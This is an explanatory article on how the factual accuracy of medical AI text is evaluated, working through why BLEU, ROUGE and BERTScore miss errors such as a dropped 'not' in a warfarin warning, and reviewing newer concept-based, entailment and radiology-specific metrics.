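# Evaluating the factual accuracy of medical AI text without reference answers, and why BLEU and BERTScore fall short

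## What is compared with what in factual evaluation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer patients' questions, draft clinic notes and summarise hospital records. Factual evaluation checks whether what they write is correct. Clinicians can do this by reading the text, but their time is expensive and the models produce a lot of it, so researchers rely on automatic scores. The most common, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, measure how closely a model's text resembles a reference, which is a text someone wrote in advance. Newer methods check the model's statements against something other than a reference.

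Suppose a patient writes that a scan has shown mild, uncomplicated diverticulitis, and asks what this means. A model replies: "Acute diverticulitis is an inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the bowel. You need an operation to remove the affected section." The first sentence is true, but the second is false because doctors treat most uncomplicated cases without surgery. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives a nearly identical sentence as its example of a treatment error, in a list of medical mistakes revised with a panel of clinicians. The reply also should have told the patient to seek urgent care if the pain gets worse or a fever develops.

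A grader needs medical knowledge, remembered or looked up, to accept the first sentence and reject the second. The patient's scan report would not help much, because it describes this patient's bowel and contains no general advice on when to operate. To notice the missing warning, the grader also needs an idea of what a complete reply contains, because nothing in the two sentences shows that the warning is missing.

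### Claims, references and sources

A claim is one statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) write each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, as in "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (a disease in which the airways widen permanently). The diverticulitis reply has two claims, or three if one counts the need for an operation separately from the kind of operation.

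A reference answer is a text that someone wrote or approved in advance as a good answer. Similarity metrics compare the model's output with it, on the assumption that closer output is better. This assumption is shaky because people who summarise the same text choose rather different words. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries of news articles and other documents against other people's summaries of the same document. The average score on ROUGE-L, a similarity metric, was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on each of three datasets.

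The source is the material the model had to work from, such as a patient's notes or a recorded consultation. Some tasks come with a lot of source material, but a general health question comes with almost none.

### Faithful and false, true and unfaithful

A claim is factual if it is true according to established knowledge, and faithful if the source supports it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had human raters judge the two properties separately in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

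They come apart easily in medicine. Say a hospital record lists type 1 diabetes because a clerk once picked the wrong code, and the patient in fact has type 2. A summary that gives the diagnosis as type 1 is faithful to the record and false. The case is realistic: Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, warn that health data can contain conflicting or incorrect information. Now take a consultation in which nobody mentions side effects, and a model that adds to its summary "metformin can cause diarrhoea". That is true, and the source gives it no support. (Had the model written that the doctor warned the patient about diarrhoea, the claim would be unfaithful and false as well.)

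Checkers often express faithfulness in terms of entailment. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. A checker labels each claim as entailed by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. *CuraView* (2026), which compares clinical documents with patient records, for example, has a separate category for clinically relevant claims for which it can find neither support nor conflict.

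Studies disagree about how much of this unsupported material is true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, while Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) report in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of this material is factual. The results may differ partly because the studies judged different units. Maynez and colleagues asked raters whether a whole sentence was true, so a summary with a correctly guessed year and an invented politician counted as false. Cao and colleagues classified individual names and other entities. This difference is one reason to evaluate claim by claim.

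Researchers use the word "hallucination" for failures of both factuality and faithfulness, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper from the company Augnito, illustrates how much a looser definition can change the rate. A language model wrote clinical notes from 100 consultations, and a second model graded them. When told to flag anything the transcript did not explicitly contain, the grader flagged 35.2% of claims on average. It was then told to allow inferences that a trained clinician would draw, such as a likely peptic ulcer from burning upper abdominal pain and antacid use, and was given access to medical terminologies. The rate dropped to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%, though the grader and the humans may not have flagged the same claims. The notes were the same in both runs, so the drop of about three quarters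 came from the new rules and the terminologies together.

Factuality is also hard to define precisely. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) defines it as being correct and verifiable against established clinical knowledge, but notes that this can be a grey area when guidelines change or experts differ. After a guideline change, a claim that was factual a year earlier can be outdated.

### Checking without a reference answer

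Reference-free evaluation uses no reference answer. It may still use plenty of evidence, and methods differ mainly in where they get it. A checker can compare an output with four things:

- the source
- outside medical knowledge, such as guidelines, research papers or a database
- whatever a judge model learned in training
- the same model's other answers to the same question

A checker that uses the patient's file as the source would find no planned operation and mark the surgery claim as unsupported. It would probably mark the correct definition of diverticulitis as unsupported too, because doctors do not write textbook definitions in patients' files.

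This reply is better checked against outside knowledge, since both claims concern general medicine. Zhou and colleagues' system, FAITH, looks claims up in a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts joined by named relations such as "drug A, contraindicated in, disease B". Their main graph holds 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations. Some terms still have no match in it, and FAITH labels claims containing them unverifiable and leaves them out of the score.

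An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers instruct to grade another model's output. It can rely only on its training, so it is quick to set up. Zhou and colleagues object that judges can hallucinate too, and a judge that has wrongly learned that diverticulitis calls for surgery will accept that claim in the text it grades.

A model can produce different outputs from the same input, which McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) list among the difficulties of evaluation in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. Comparing a model's answers with each other uses this variation to detect errors. If six replies out of ten recommend an operation and four advise against it, some of them must be wrong. If all ten recommend it, the method flags no error.

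Real systems mix these. The more lenient grader in the Augnito study had the transcript, the terminologies and its own training to draw on.

None of them catches the missing warning about fever and pain if it only checks the claims one at a time. A reference answer has an advantage here, because a good one would contain the warning, and an output without it would resemble the reference a little less. Maynez and colleagues make a related point about entailment scores, which a model could score well on by copying the first sentence of the source, since the source always entails it. They recommend pairing such scores with a reference-based metric like ROUGE.

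### How similarity metrics came to medicine

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a machine translation with a human reference translation. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, compares a summary with a reference summary. Both count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced in 2019, also needs a reference, but it compares word vectors instead of looking for exact matches. These vectors are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context, so "consumers prefer imported cars" can count as close to "people like foreign cars". The main tests of BERTScore used the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems.

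Turning a consultation into a note resembles summarising, so the existing tools for scoring summaries seemed to suit medical text generation too. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, reviewed 113 studies from 2018 to 2024 and found that 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore. Only 36 had people rate the output on a numbered scale. Lyu and colleagues attribute the popularity of the word-counting metrics to how easy they are to calculate.

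Recent papers still score medical text by its similarity to a reference. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) scores medical summaries with BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and treats BERTScore as the check on meaning. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built on real clinical text, uses an average of ROUGE scores as its main measure for question answering and summarisation because that average separated the models more clearly than the alternatives did. That is a weak reason if the aim is accuracy, since a metric can also separate models by length or style. Interpreting the differences requires comparing the scores with something outside the metric.

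### How researchers test a metric

Researchers usually test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgment. They ask clinicians to rate a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs, and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation ranges from -1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, at 0 they show no such relation, and at -1 one falls as the other rises.

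Here are five invented answers, with clinicians' ratings for accuracy (5 is best) and the scores of an invented metric.

| Answer | Clinicians' rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 | 0.35 |
| C | 3 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 |
| E | 1 | 0.20 |

Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves. With x for the ratings, y for the scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

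r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The averages are 3 and 0.40. Answer A is 2 above the first average and 0.50 above the second, so it adds 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 to the numerator. All five contributions add up to 1.45. The denominator is √(10 × 0.325), or about 1.80, so r is about 0.80. It is below 1 mainly because A's score is much higher than the rest, which keeps the points from lying on a straight line.

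Spearman's correlation uses only rank order. The metric ranks the answers in the same order as the clinicians, except that it swaps C and D. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Here it gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Kendall's correlation, also common, is based on pairs of answers. The metric puts nine of the ten pairs in the clinicians' order and reverses one, so the correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

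Now suppose answer E copies the reference almost word for word but drops a "not", so the metric gives it 0.95. Pearson's correlation falls to -0.02 and Spearman's to -0.10. This one dangerous answer eliminates the correlation because there are only five answers, whereas in a set of five hundred the same error would barely change it.

McKinney and colleagues caution that correlation differs from agreement, meaning that two sets of values coincide on the same scale. Halving every score in the table would leave all three correlations unchanged, so a high correlation cannot be used to determine which score is safe enough.

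A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on what the humans rated. In Maynez and colleagues' study of news summaries, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.190 with faithfulness and 0.116 with factuality, while an entailment score had correlations of 0.431 and 0.264. A study using ratings of overall quality might have found different correlations. Clinicians also do not always agree with one another, so their ratings are an imperfect standard.

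### Ranking answers, ranking models and finding the false claim

The five-answer example tests whether a metric can rank answers. Translation researchers often wanted to rank whole systems, which is easier because errors on individual sentences cancel out when scores are averaged. Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of test, calling them segment-level and system-level. When they compared systems translating from Czech into English, even plain BLEU reached a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with human judgments, though over only five systems. A high system-level correlation is weak evidence of how well a metric scores any single sentence.

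Model rankings can also be unreliable. *References Matter* reports that with one reference per text, BLEU and ROUGE rankings of summarisation models depended heavily on whose reference the researchers used.

Finding the false claim matters most to someone about to act on an answer, but a single score for the whole text does not identify that claim. Zhou and colleagues tried all of these tests on FAITH. Its scores differed significantly between all five models they compared, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore on average gave the models similar scores. A significant difference does not by itself mean that the order is right. To test how well the metrics rank answers, 20 British clinicians graded replies to a pool of 16 questions. The Pearson correlation with their judgments was 0.696 for FAITH and 0.081 for BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU.

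The clinicians then marked the most incorrect claim in each reply they had faulted on factuality. About two thirds of the claims FAITH singled out were ones the clinicians had marked (precision 0.65), and it missed about four in ten of the marked claims (recall 0.59). In 83.6% of the replies, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, which is a much stronger result for a reply with thirty claims than for one with six.

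## What the formulas of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks about painkillers. The reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin", because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. One model omits "not" and writes "Do take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin". Another correctly writes "Avoid ibuprofen if you use warfarin". BLEU scores the dangerous answer at about 0.77 out of 1 and the correct answer at 0.

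### BLEU

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the n-gram precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

All eight words of the dangerous sentence appear in the reference, so p₁ is 8/8. Of its seven word pairs, only "Do take" is missing from the reference, so p₂ is 6/7. Only one three-word sequence and one four-word sequence span the gap left by "not", so p₃ is 5/6 and p₄ is 4/5.

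Papineni and colleagues also clipped the matches, so an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output that only repeated the word "warfarin" would have a perfect p₁ if the reference contained that word.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU includes a brevity penalty (BP) because precision alone favours short outputs. If the output's length c is greater than the reference's length r, BP is 1. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c). The dangerous sentence has eight words and the reference has nine, so BP is e^(−1/8), or about 0.88. The four precisions multiply to 4/7, whose fourth root is about 0.87, so the BLEU score is 0.87 × 0.88, or about 0.77.

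The correct sentence shares three of its six words with the reference ("ibuprofen", "you" and "warfarin"), so p₁ is 1/2. It shares no word pair, so p₂ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. Some software avoids this by smoothing. One version adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄, which gives the correct sentence a score of 0.15 and the dangerous one 0.78. Zeros are also rarer when BLEU is run on a whole test set, as its designers intended, because it pools the matches from all the sentences before dividing.

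BLEU accepts several references at once, which helps it credit paraphrases. With "Avoid ibuprofen if you use warfarin" as a second reference, the correct sentence would score 1, but the dangerous one would still score 0.77.

### ROUGE

ROUGE-N also counts shared n-grams, but in its original form it divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

ROUGE-N = matched n-grams / n-grams in the reference

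ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. Recall suits summaries, which can fail by leaving things out. For single words, the dangerous sentence has a recall of 8/9 and the correct one 3/9. For word pairs, recall is 6/8 for the dangerous sentence and 0 for the correct one.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, recall is L/r and precision is L/c. Researchers usually combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

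F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (r + c)

The dangerous sentence contains eight of the reference's nine words in order, so its F1 is 16/17, or 0.94. The correct sentence shares only "ibuprofen … you … warfarin" with the reference, so its F1 is 6/15, or 0.40.

### Six versions of the warning

The table adds four more outputs, each compared with the same reference.

| Output | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
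|---|---|---|---|
| Do take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin | No | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Avoid ibuprofen if you use warfarin | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Do not take ibuprofen when you are taking warfarin | Yes | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Do not take paracetamol while you are taking warfarin | No, wrong drug | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin because it can cause serious bleeding | Yes | 0.55 | 0.75 |
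| Do not take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin because it can prevent serious bleeding | No, false reason | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Replacing "while" with "when" lowers both scores more than dropping "not" does, and exactly as much as naming the wrong drug. Neither formula accounts for a word's meaning or its role in the sentence, so the score depends only on how many words match and where the mismatches occur. BLEU drops further for "when" because a new word in the middle of the sentence breaks four runs of four words, while the missing "not" breaks only one.

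Adding a true explanation lowers BLEU from 1 to 0.55. Replacing "cause" with "prevent" makes the explanation false but leaves the scores unchanged, because neither word is in the reference. Real answers often contain more than the reference does. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* that replies from medical chatbots differed so much in length from the standard answers that BLEU and ROUGE were not effective. They instead asked GPT-4 whether each reply fully, partly or not at all implied the standard answer. This removes the penalty for additions, whether true or false, so a reply that implies the standard answer isn't penalized for also adding something dangerous.

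These sentences are so short that one word is a large part of each. If the warning is in the middle of a 201-word reference and the output copies everything except "not", ROUGE-L rises to 0.998 and BLEU to about 0.99. Both formulas average over the whole text, so a false claim counts for less the longer the answer is. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably why such metrics, which measure overall similarity, often correlate poorly with the judgments of clinicians, who look at whether specific claims are true.

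### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces the exact match with a degree of similarity, using the contextual vectors mentioned earlier. Every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector, and the similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), for example, have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. Real ones have hundreds of numbers or more.

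BERTScore then pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the output and averages these similarities to get recall. For precision it starts from the output's tokens instead. With xᵢ for the vectors of the r reference tokens and yⱼ for those of the c output tokens:

recall = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/c) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. The matching is greedy, so each token matches the most similar token in the other text, even if another token already matches it. For example, "not" and "take" can both match "Avoid".

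This raises the score of the correct warfarin sentence, because "if" is close to "while" and "use" is close to "taking", and these words contributed nothing to BLEU. *WILSON* (2026), which scores computer-written pathology text, likewise notes that BLEU and ROUGE treat synonyms and reworded clinical phrases as total mismatches.

The dangerous sentence may still get a high BERTScore. If each word counts as one token, all eight of its tokens also appear in the reference, and "not" is the only one of the reference's nine tokens without a match. If the matching words had a similarity of 1 and the best similarity for "not" were 0, precision would be 1, recall would be 8/9 and F1 would be 0.94, the same as ROUGE-L. In practice, the best similarity for "not" will be above 0, which raises the score. The matching words' vectors will also differ a little because "not" is missing from their context,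 which lowers the score. How much they differ depends on how strongly negation affects the model's vectors.

The effect often seems to be weak. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, describe an experiment by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT, the model BERTScore is named after, filled gaps in statements such as "a robin is a …". It predicted the right category, and still predicted it after she inserted a "not" that made it wrong. Anschütz and colleagues retrained BLEURT, a metric that learns from human ratings, on sentences paired with their negations. It became much more sensitive to negation but still reacted only weakly to changed numbers. Such retraining seems to help a metric detect mainly the kinds of errors included in its training data.

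### Opposites, numbers and units

Language models learn their vectors largely by predicting missing words. "Stopped" fits most of the gaps that "started" fits, so the two words get similar vectors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors, calls this the antonymy problem and attributes to it the average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical error.

*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a clinic note. The reference is "Low back pain started 8 years ago" and the output is "Back pain stopped 8 days ago". The ROUGE-L score is 0.62, well above the 0.40 for the correct warfarin sentence, even though ROUGE-L treats "stopped" and "days" as mismatches. BERTScore can pair those words with "started" and "years", which have similar vectors, so the tolerance that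 makes it better at paraphrase also makes it more lenient with these errors.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that BERTScore "finds it difficult to detect factual errors". They compared human and BERTScore rankings of 560 translations by similarity to their references. A translation that changed a lack of German to a lack of English was ranked 558th by people but 131st by BERTScore. Conversely, a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in was ranked 124th by people but 551st by BERTScore. Medical text contains many such conversions, for example between 0.5 g and 500 mg.

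Contextual vectors carry some information about word order. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore was better than the word-counting metrics at distinguishing real paraphrases from sentences with swapped words, as when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York".

### What a BERTScore of 0.85 means

A cosine can in theory lie anywhere between -1 and 1, but raw BERTScores cluster near the top. To find out how much of a score comes for free, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences for each language and model and averaged the pairs' scores. They used this average as a baseline b and rescaled the metric:

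rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

One German-to-English translation system had a raw BERTScore F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664. These scores imply that the baseline, which is the score for two unrelated English sentences, is about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the model the BERTScore paper recommends for English.

*WILSON* uses the same model, reports raw scores of about 0.83 to 0.89, and attributes this high range to the credit BERTScore gives to synonyms. The baseline is a better explanation for most of it. Rescaled with the same settings, those scores would run from about 0 to 0.35. Rescaling changes no rankings, so it makes the numbers easier to read without making the metric more accurate. It does show how little room the raw score has to reflect errors. In *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models draw conclusions from medical studies, average raw scores were 0.835 to 0.855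 with correct evidence and 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence.

BERTScores from different papers are often not comparable, because the vectors can come from any suitable model. Zhou and colleagues used voyage-3-large, and Ben Abacha and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa.

BERT-based metrics are also limited to 512 tokens at a time. Ben Abacha and colleagues studied a large collection of real medical notes in which 31% of the summaries were longer than that. They split long texts into overlapping segments and joined the resulting vectors.

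### Giving important words more weight

In its basic form BERTScore counts every token equally, as BLEU and ROUGE do with words. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weight, the inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer words:

idf(w) = −log(share of the references that contain w)

If "warfarin" occurs in 1 of 100 references and "not" in 30, their weights are about 4.6 and 1.2. A missing "warfarin" lowers the score more, as it should, but a missing "not" lowers it relatively little.

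Ben Abacha and colleagues designed MedBERTScore, which doubles the weight of words with a clinical meaning. In the warfarin example those words are presumably "ibuprofen" and "warfarin", and the dangerous output contains both. If "not" keeps its ordinary weight, its share of the total weight falls from one ninth to one eleventh. The doubling therefore makes the metric more sensitive to a wrong drug but less sensitive to reversed advice.

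### Where the reference enters

All three scores require a reference text. BLEU uses it to count matching n-grams and set the brevity penalty, while ROUGE counts matches against it and divides by its length. BERTScore calculates how similar each token is to tokens in the other text. If the source replaced the reference, the formulas would still produce a number, but it would measure how much the output resembles the source. A clinic note that condensed a long consultation well would therefore score badly.

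Even with a proper reference, much of a text's resemblance to it can come from things other than the patient's medical facts. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of turning role-played consultations into clinical notes, and compared the results with notes that experts had checked and rewritten. One method found the training consultation with the most similar medical concepts and returned that other patient's note unchanged. Across 40 test consultations, these borrowed notes had an average ROUGE-L of 40.5 out of 100, against 46.0 for GPT-4. On the part of the note covering the patient's history, their BERTScore was 72.1, higher than GPT-4's 63.3.

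The notes in the collection share headings and stock phrases. A note borrowed from another patient reproduces them, but GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate them, which probably explains much of why it scored lower than the borrowed note.

### MEDCON

Yim and colleagues also introduced a metric that ignores style. MEDCON compares the medical concepts in the two texts, using the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies that groups different names for the same thing. "High blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as one concept. A program called QuickUMLS finds the concepts by matching strings of text against the UMLS, and MEDCON keeps those in seven categories, including drugs, disorders and anatomy. If A is the set of concepts in the output and B the set in the reference, the score is

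MEDCON = 2 × (number of concepts in both A and B) / (number in A + number in B)

This is F1 again, with concepts in place of words. It separated the borrowed notes from GPT-4's much more clearly, at 33.3 against 57.8.

If the program finds only the drug names in the warfarin reference, the set is {ibuprofen, warfarin}. "Avoid ibuprofen if you use warfarin" contains both and scores 1, so MEDCON solves the paraphrase problem. Naming paracetamol instead of ibuprofen lowers the score to 0.50, which is also an improvement on BLEU and ROUGE. But "Do take ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin" also scores 1. Yim and colleagues note that MEDCON does not record assertion status, which is whether the text affirms or denies a concept. "No evidence of pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia" have the same concepts. The true explanation about bleeding adds a concept that the reference lacks, which lowers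 the score to 0.80.

MEDCON also does not measure how the concepts relate to each other. If a note says that a patient takes metformin for diabetes and is allergic to penicillin, a model could swap the two drugs without changing the set of concepts. Doses, durations and procedures do not belong to any of the seven categories. The diverticulitis reply discussed earlier falsely claimed that the patient needed an operation, and MEDCON would not count the operation.

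MEDCON only checks which concepts are present, so it can give a high score to a text that is not a note. When Yim and colleagues submitted the whole transcript of each consultation as the "note", the transcripts scored 55.7 on MEDCON, about two points below GPT-4 and above every model they had trained for the task. The transcripts scored 30.6 on ROUGE-L, so each metric can offset the other's errors in such cases. Yim and colleagues averaged MEDCON with ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT for their final ranking of each part of the note. Averaging helps less with a missing "not", which can have little effect on ROUGE and BERTScore and has none on MEDCON.

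These calculations don't show how often such failures matter in practice. Sentences on which a formula fails are easy to construct, and the warfarin pair is close to the worst case for BLEU. Real models may rarely reproduce the reference exactly except for one critical missing word. A model that gives bad advice may also word it quite differently from a good reference, and it would then get a deservedly low score even though the metric had not detected the error. If most errors were like that, BLEU could rank answers reasonably well despite the flaws described above.

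## Controlled tests that change the wording or the facts

The six warfarin answers were a small controlled test. Each differed from the reference in a known way, so any change in score had a known cause. Researchers do the same with real medical reports, either rewording a report without changing its meaning or changing one of its facts. A good metric's score should barely change when only the wording is different, but change clearly when a fact is.

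A correlation with clinicians' ratings can't isolate a cause the way a controlled test can. If reports with low BLEU scores also get low ratings, their errors may have lowered the BLEU scores, or the inaccurate reports may just be shorter. When two copies of a report differ only in whether a fracture is on the left or the right, length can't explain a difference in score. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an early version of this design for general text, GO FIGURE (2021), which inserts errors into a reference summary and calculates the Pearson correlation between the number of errors and the metric's score. For a good metric, the correlation should be close to -1.

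### How ReEvalMed's authors built their errors

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the design to chest X-ray reports in *ReEvalMed*. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 70 real reports, changing one aspect in each rewrite. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and rewrite. Half of the pairs contain a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change diagnosis or treatment, and the other half contain a harmless change.

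In one harmful pair, "no evidence of pneumothorax" (air that has leaked into the space around a lung) becomes "pneumothorax is present". In another, a 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm mass. In one of the harmless pairs, a breathing tube's distance from the point where the windpipe divides changes from "within 1 cm" to "within 0.9 cm".

The rewrites cover 12 aspects. For location, severity, description and change over time, Li and colleagues made ten harmful and ten harmless pairs for each of three error types: omissions, inventions and inaccuracies. The other eight aspects, which include negation and size, have ten harmful and ten harmless pairs each.

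### Metrics that compare findings or errors

Li and colleagues tested nine metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Two more were general-purpose: METEOR, which matches words but accepts synonyms, and AlignScore, which checks entailment. Researchers designed the other four for medical reports, and these also need a reference report:

- CheXbert F1 labels 14 chest conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in each report, and compares the labels.
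- RadGraph F1 turns each report into a graph of entities, such as "effusion" and "left", and the relations between them. It then calculates F1 over the graphs, much as MEDCON does over sets of concepts.
- RaTEScore also extracts entities but compares their vectors, with more weight on important types such as diagnoses.
- GREEN uses a language model to find and explain errors in six categories, such as missed findings, false findings and wrong locations.

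### Higher scores for harmful errors

The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Metric | Harmful error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

The reports with harmful errors scored higher than the harmless rewrites on seven of the nine metrics. The harmless rewrites scored higher on the other two, CheXbert F1 and GREEN, but only slightly.

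Scores also varied with the type of error. Reports with an inaccurate location averaged 99.5 on BERTScore and 99.9 on CheXbert F1, whose labels do not record where a finding is, but only 66.6 on GREEN. Reports with a wrong size or distance averaged 99.1 on BERTScore, 92.0 on RadGraph F1 and 83.9 on GREEN. Reports with negation errors averaged 69.2 on CheXbert F1, the lowest of the nine metrics, and 97.7 on BERTScore. Each average comes from only ten pairs.

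Li and colleagues built the two halves of the test differently, which may partly explain why the metrics did so badly overall. They kept much of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs, so that the error would be the main difference. They often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed words, so that shared text wouldn't inflate the scores. A full report with one wrong word shares almost all its text with its reference, while a reworded fragment may share very little. One harmless example changes "severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) to "moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly". These phrases are too short to share a run of four words, so without smoothing their BLEU score is 0. The average BLEU score for harmless inaccuracies of severity was also exactly 0.

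*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares authors with ReEvalMed, suggests how strong this effect is. Lu, Li and colleagues used the same 400 pairs and counted a pair as harmful if its score fell below a threshold. For each metric, they chose the threshold that maximised the lower of its accuracies on harmful and harmless pairs. BLEU classified only 19% of each group correctly, when guessing would get about 50%. Reversing the rule, so that a high BLEU score means harm, would therefore be right 81% of the time, which is better than any of the 11 scores they tested. BLEU can't measure harm, so the reversed rule must depend on something else about the pairs, most likely the amount of shared text.

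The gap between the two columns is therefore weak evidence that the metrics score harmful errors higher than harmless rewording. Each column is more informative by itself. A harmful error in a mostly unchanged report lowers BERTScore by only a few points, and harmless rewording of a short passage can reduce the BLEU score by more than half.

### Newer radiology metrics

Lu and colleagues also tested three newer metrics that use language models. RadFact splits each report into single findings and checks whether the other report entails each one. FineRadScore corrects a report line by line and grades the severity of each correction. CRIMSON weights errors by clinical significance and accounts for the patient's context.

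| Metric | Harmful errors detected | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |

The newer metrics did much better than GREEN on pairs whose construction disadvantages any metric that rewards shared text. General models that Lu and colleagues simply prompted to look for significant errors tended to be too strict. GPT-5.1 detected 98.5% of the harmful errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 91.5% and accepted 84.0%.

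Inserted errors can also serve as training data, as in MedVAL, a model trained on graded errors. Lu and colleagues generated 4,000 more pairs and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on them. After training, the model accepted 70.5% of the harmless changes, up from 8%, but it detected only 78.5% of the harmful errors, down from 96.5%.

### Do scores fall as errors get worse?

Li and colleagues also rewrote four reports at five levels of severity: changes of style, trivial factual slips, one significant error, several significant errors, and a contradiction within the report. In one contradiction, the report says that a catheter has been removed and later describes it as badly positioned. On every metric, reports with one significant error scored higher than those with trivial slips, and reports with a contradiction scored higher than those with several significant errors. Scores fell at the other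 two steps up in severity. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the amount of changed text, since the trivial slips involved larger rewrites and a contradiction needed only a short insertion. Four reports is a very small sample, but the explanation is consistent with the metrics' formulas.

In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 2,448 X-ray, CT and MRI reports. They made five versions of each report. The first changed only the wording, and the next three turned one, two and then all of the abnormal findings into normal ones. The last reversed every statement, which also introduced invented abnormalities. BLEU-4 put all five versions in the right order for 8.0% of the reports, ROUGE-L for 2.5%, GREEN for 5.3% and RaTEScore for 22.4%. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, ranked the completely reversed version above the all-normal one in 65% of cases.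 The reversed version reuses disease words from the reference, for example by changing "effusion" to "no effusion".

Yang and colleagues' own metric, RadSEM, got the full order right for 81.9%. It splits both reports into sentences with one finding each and never matches sentences that contradict each other. RadSEM had an advantage on this test because its developers built the test with the same splitting rules, and because GPT-5 both assembled the altered reports and did RadSEM's matching.

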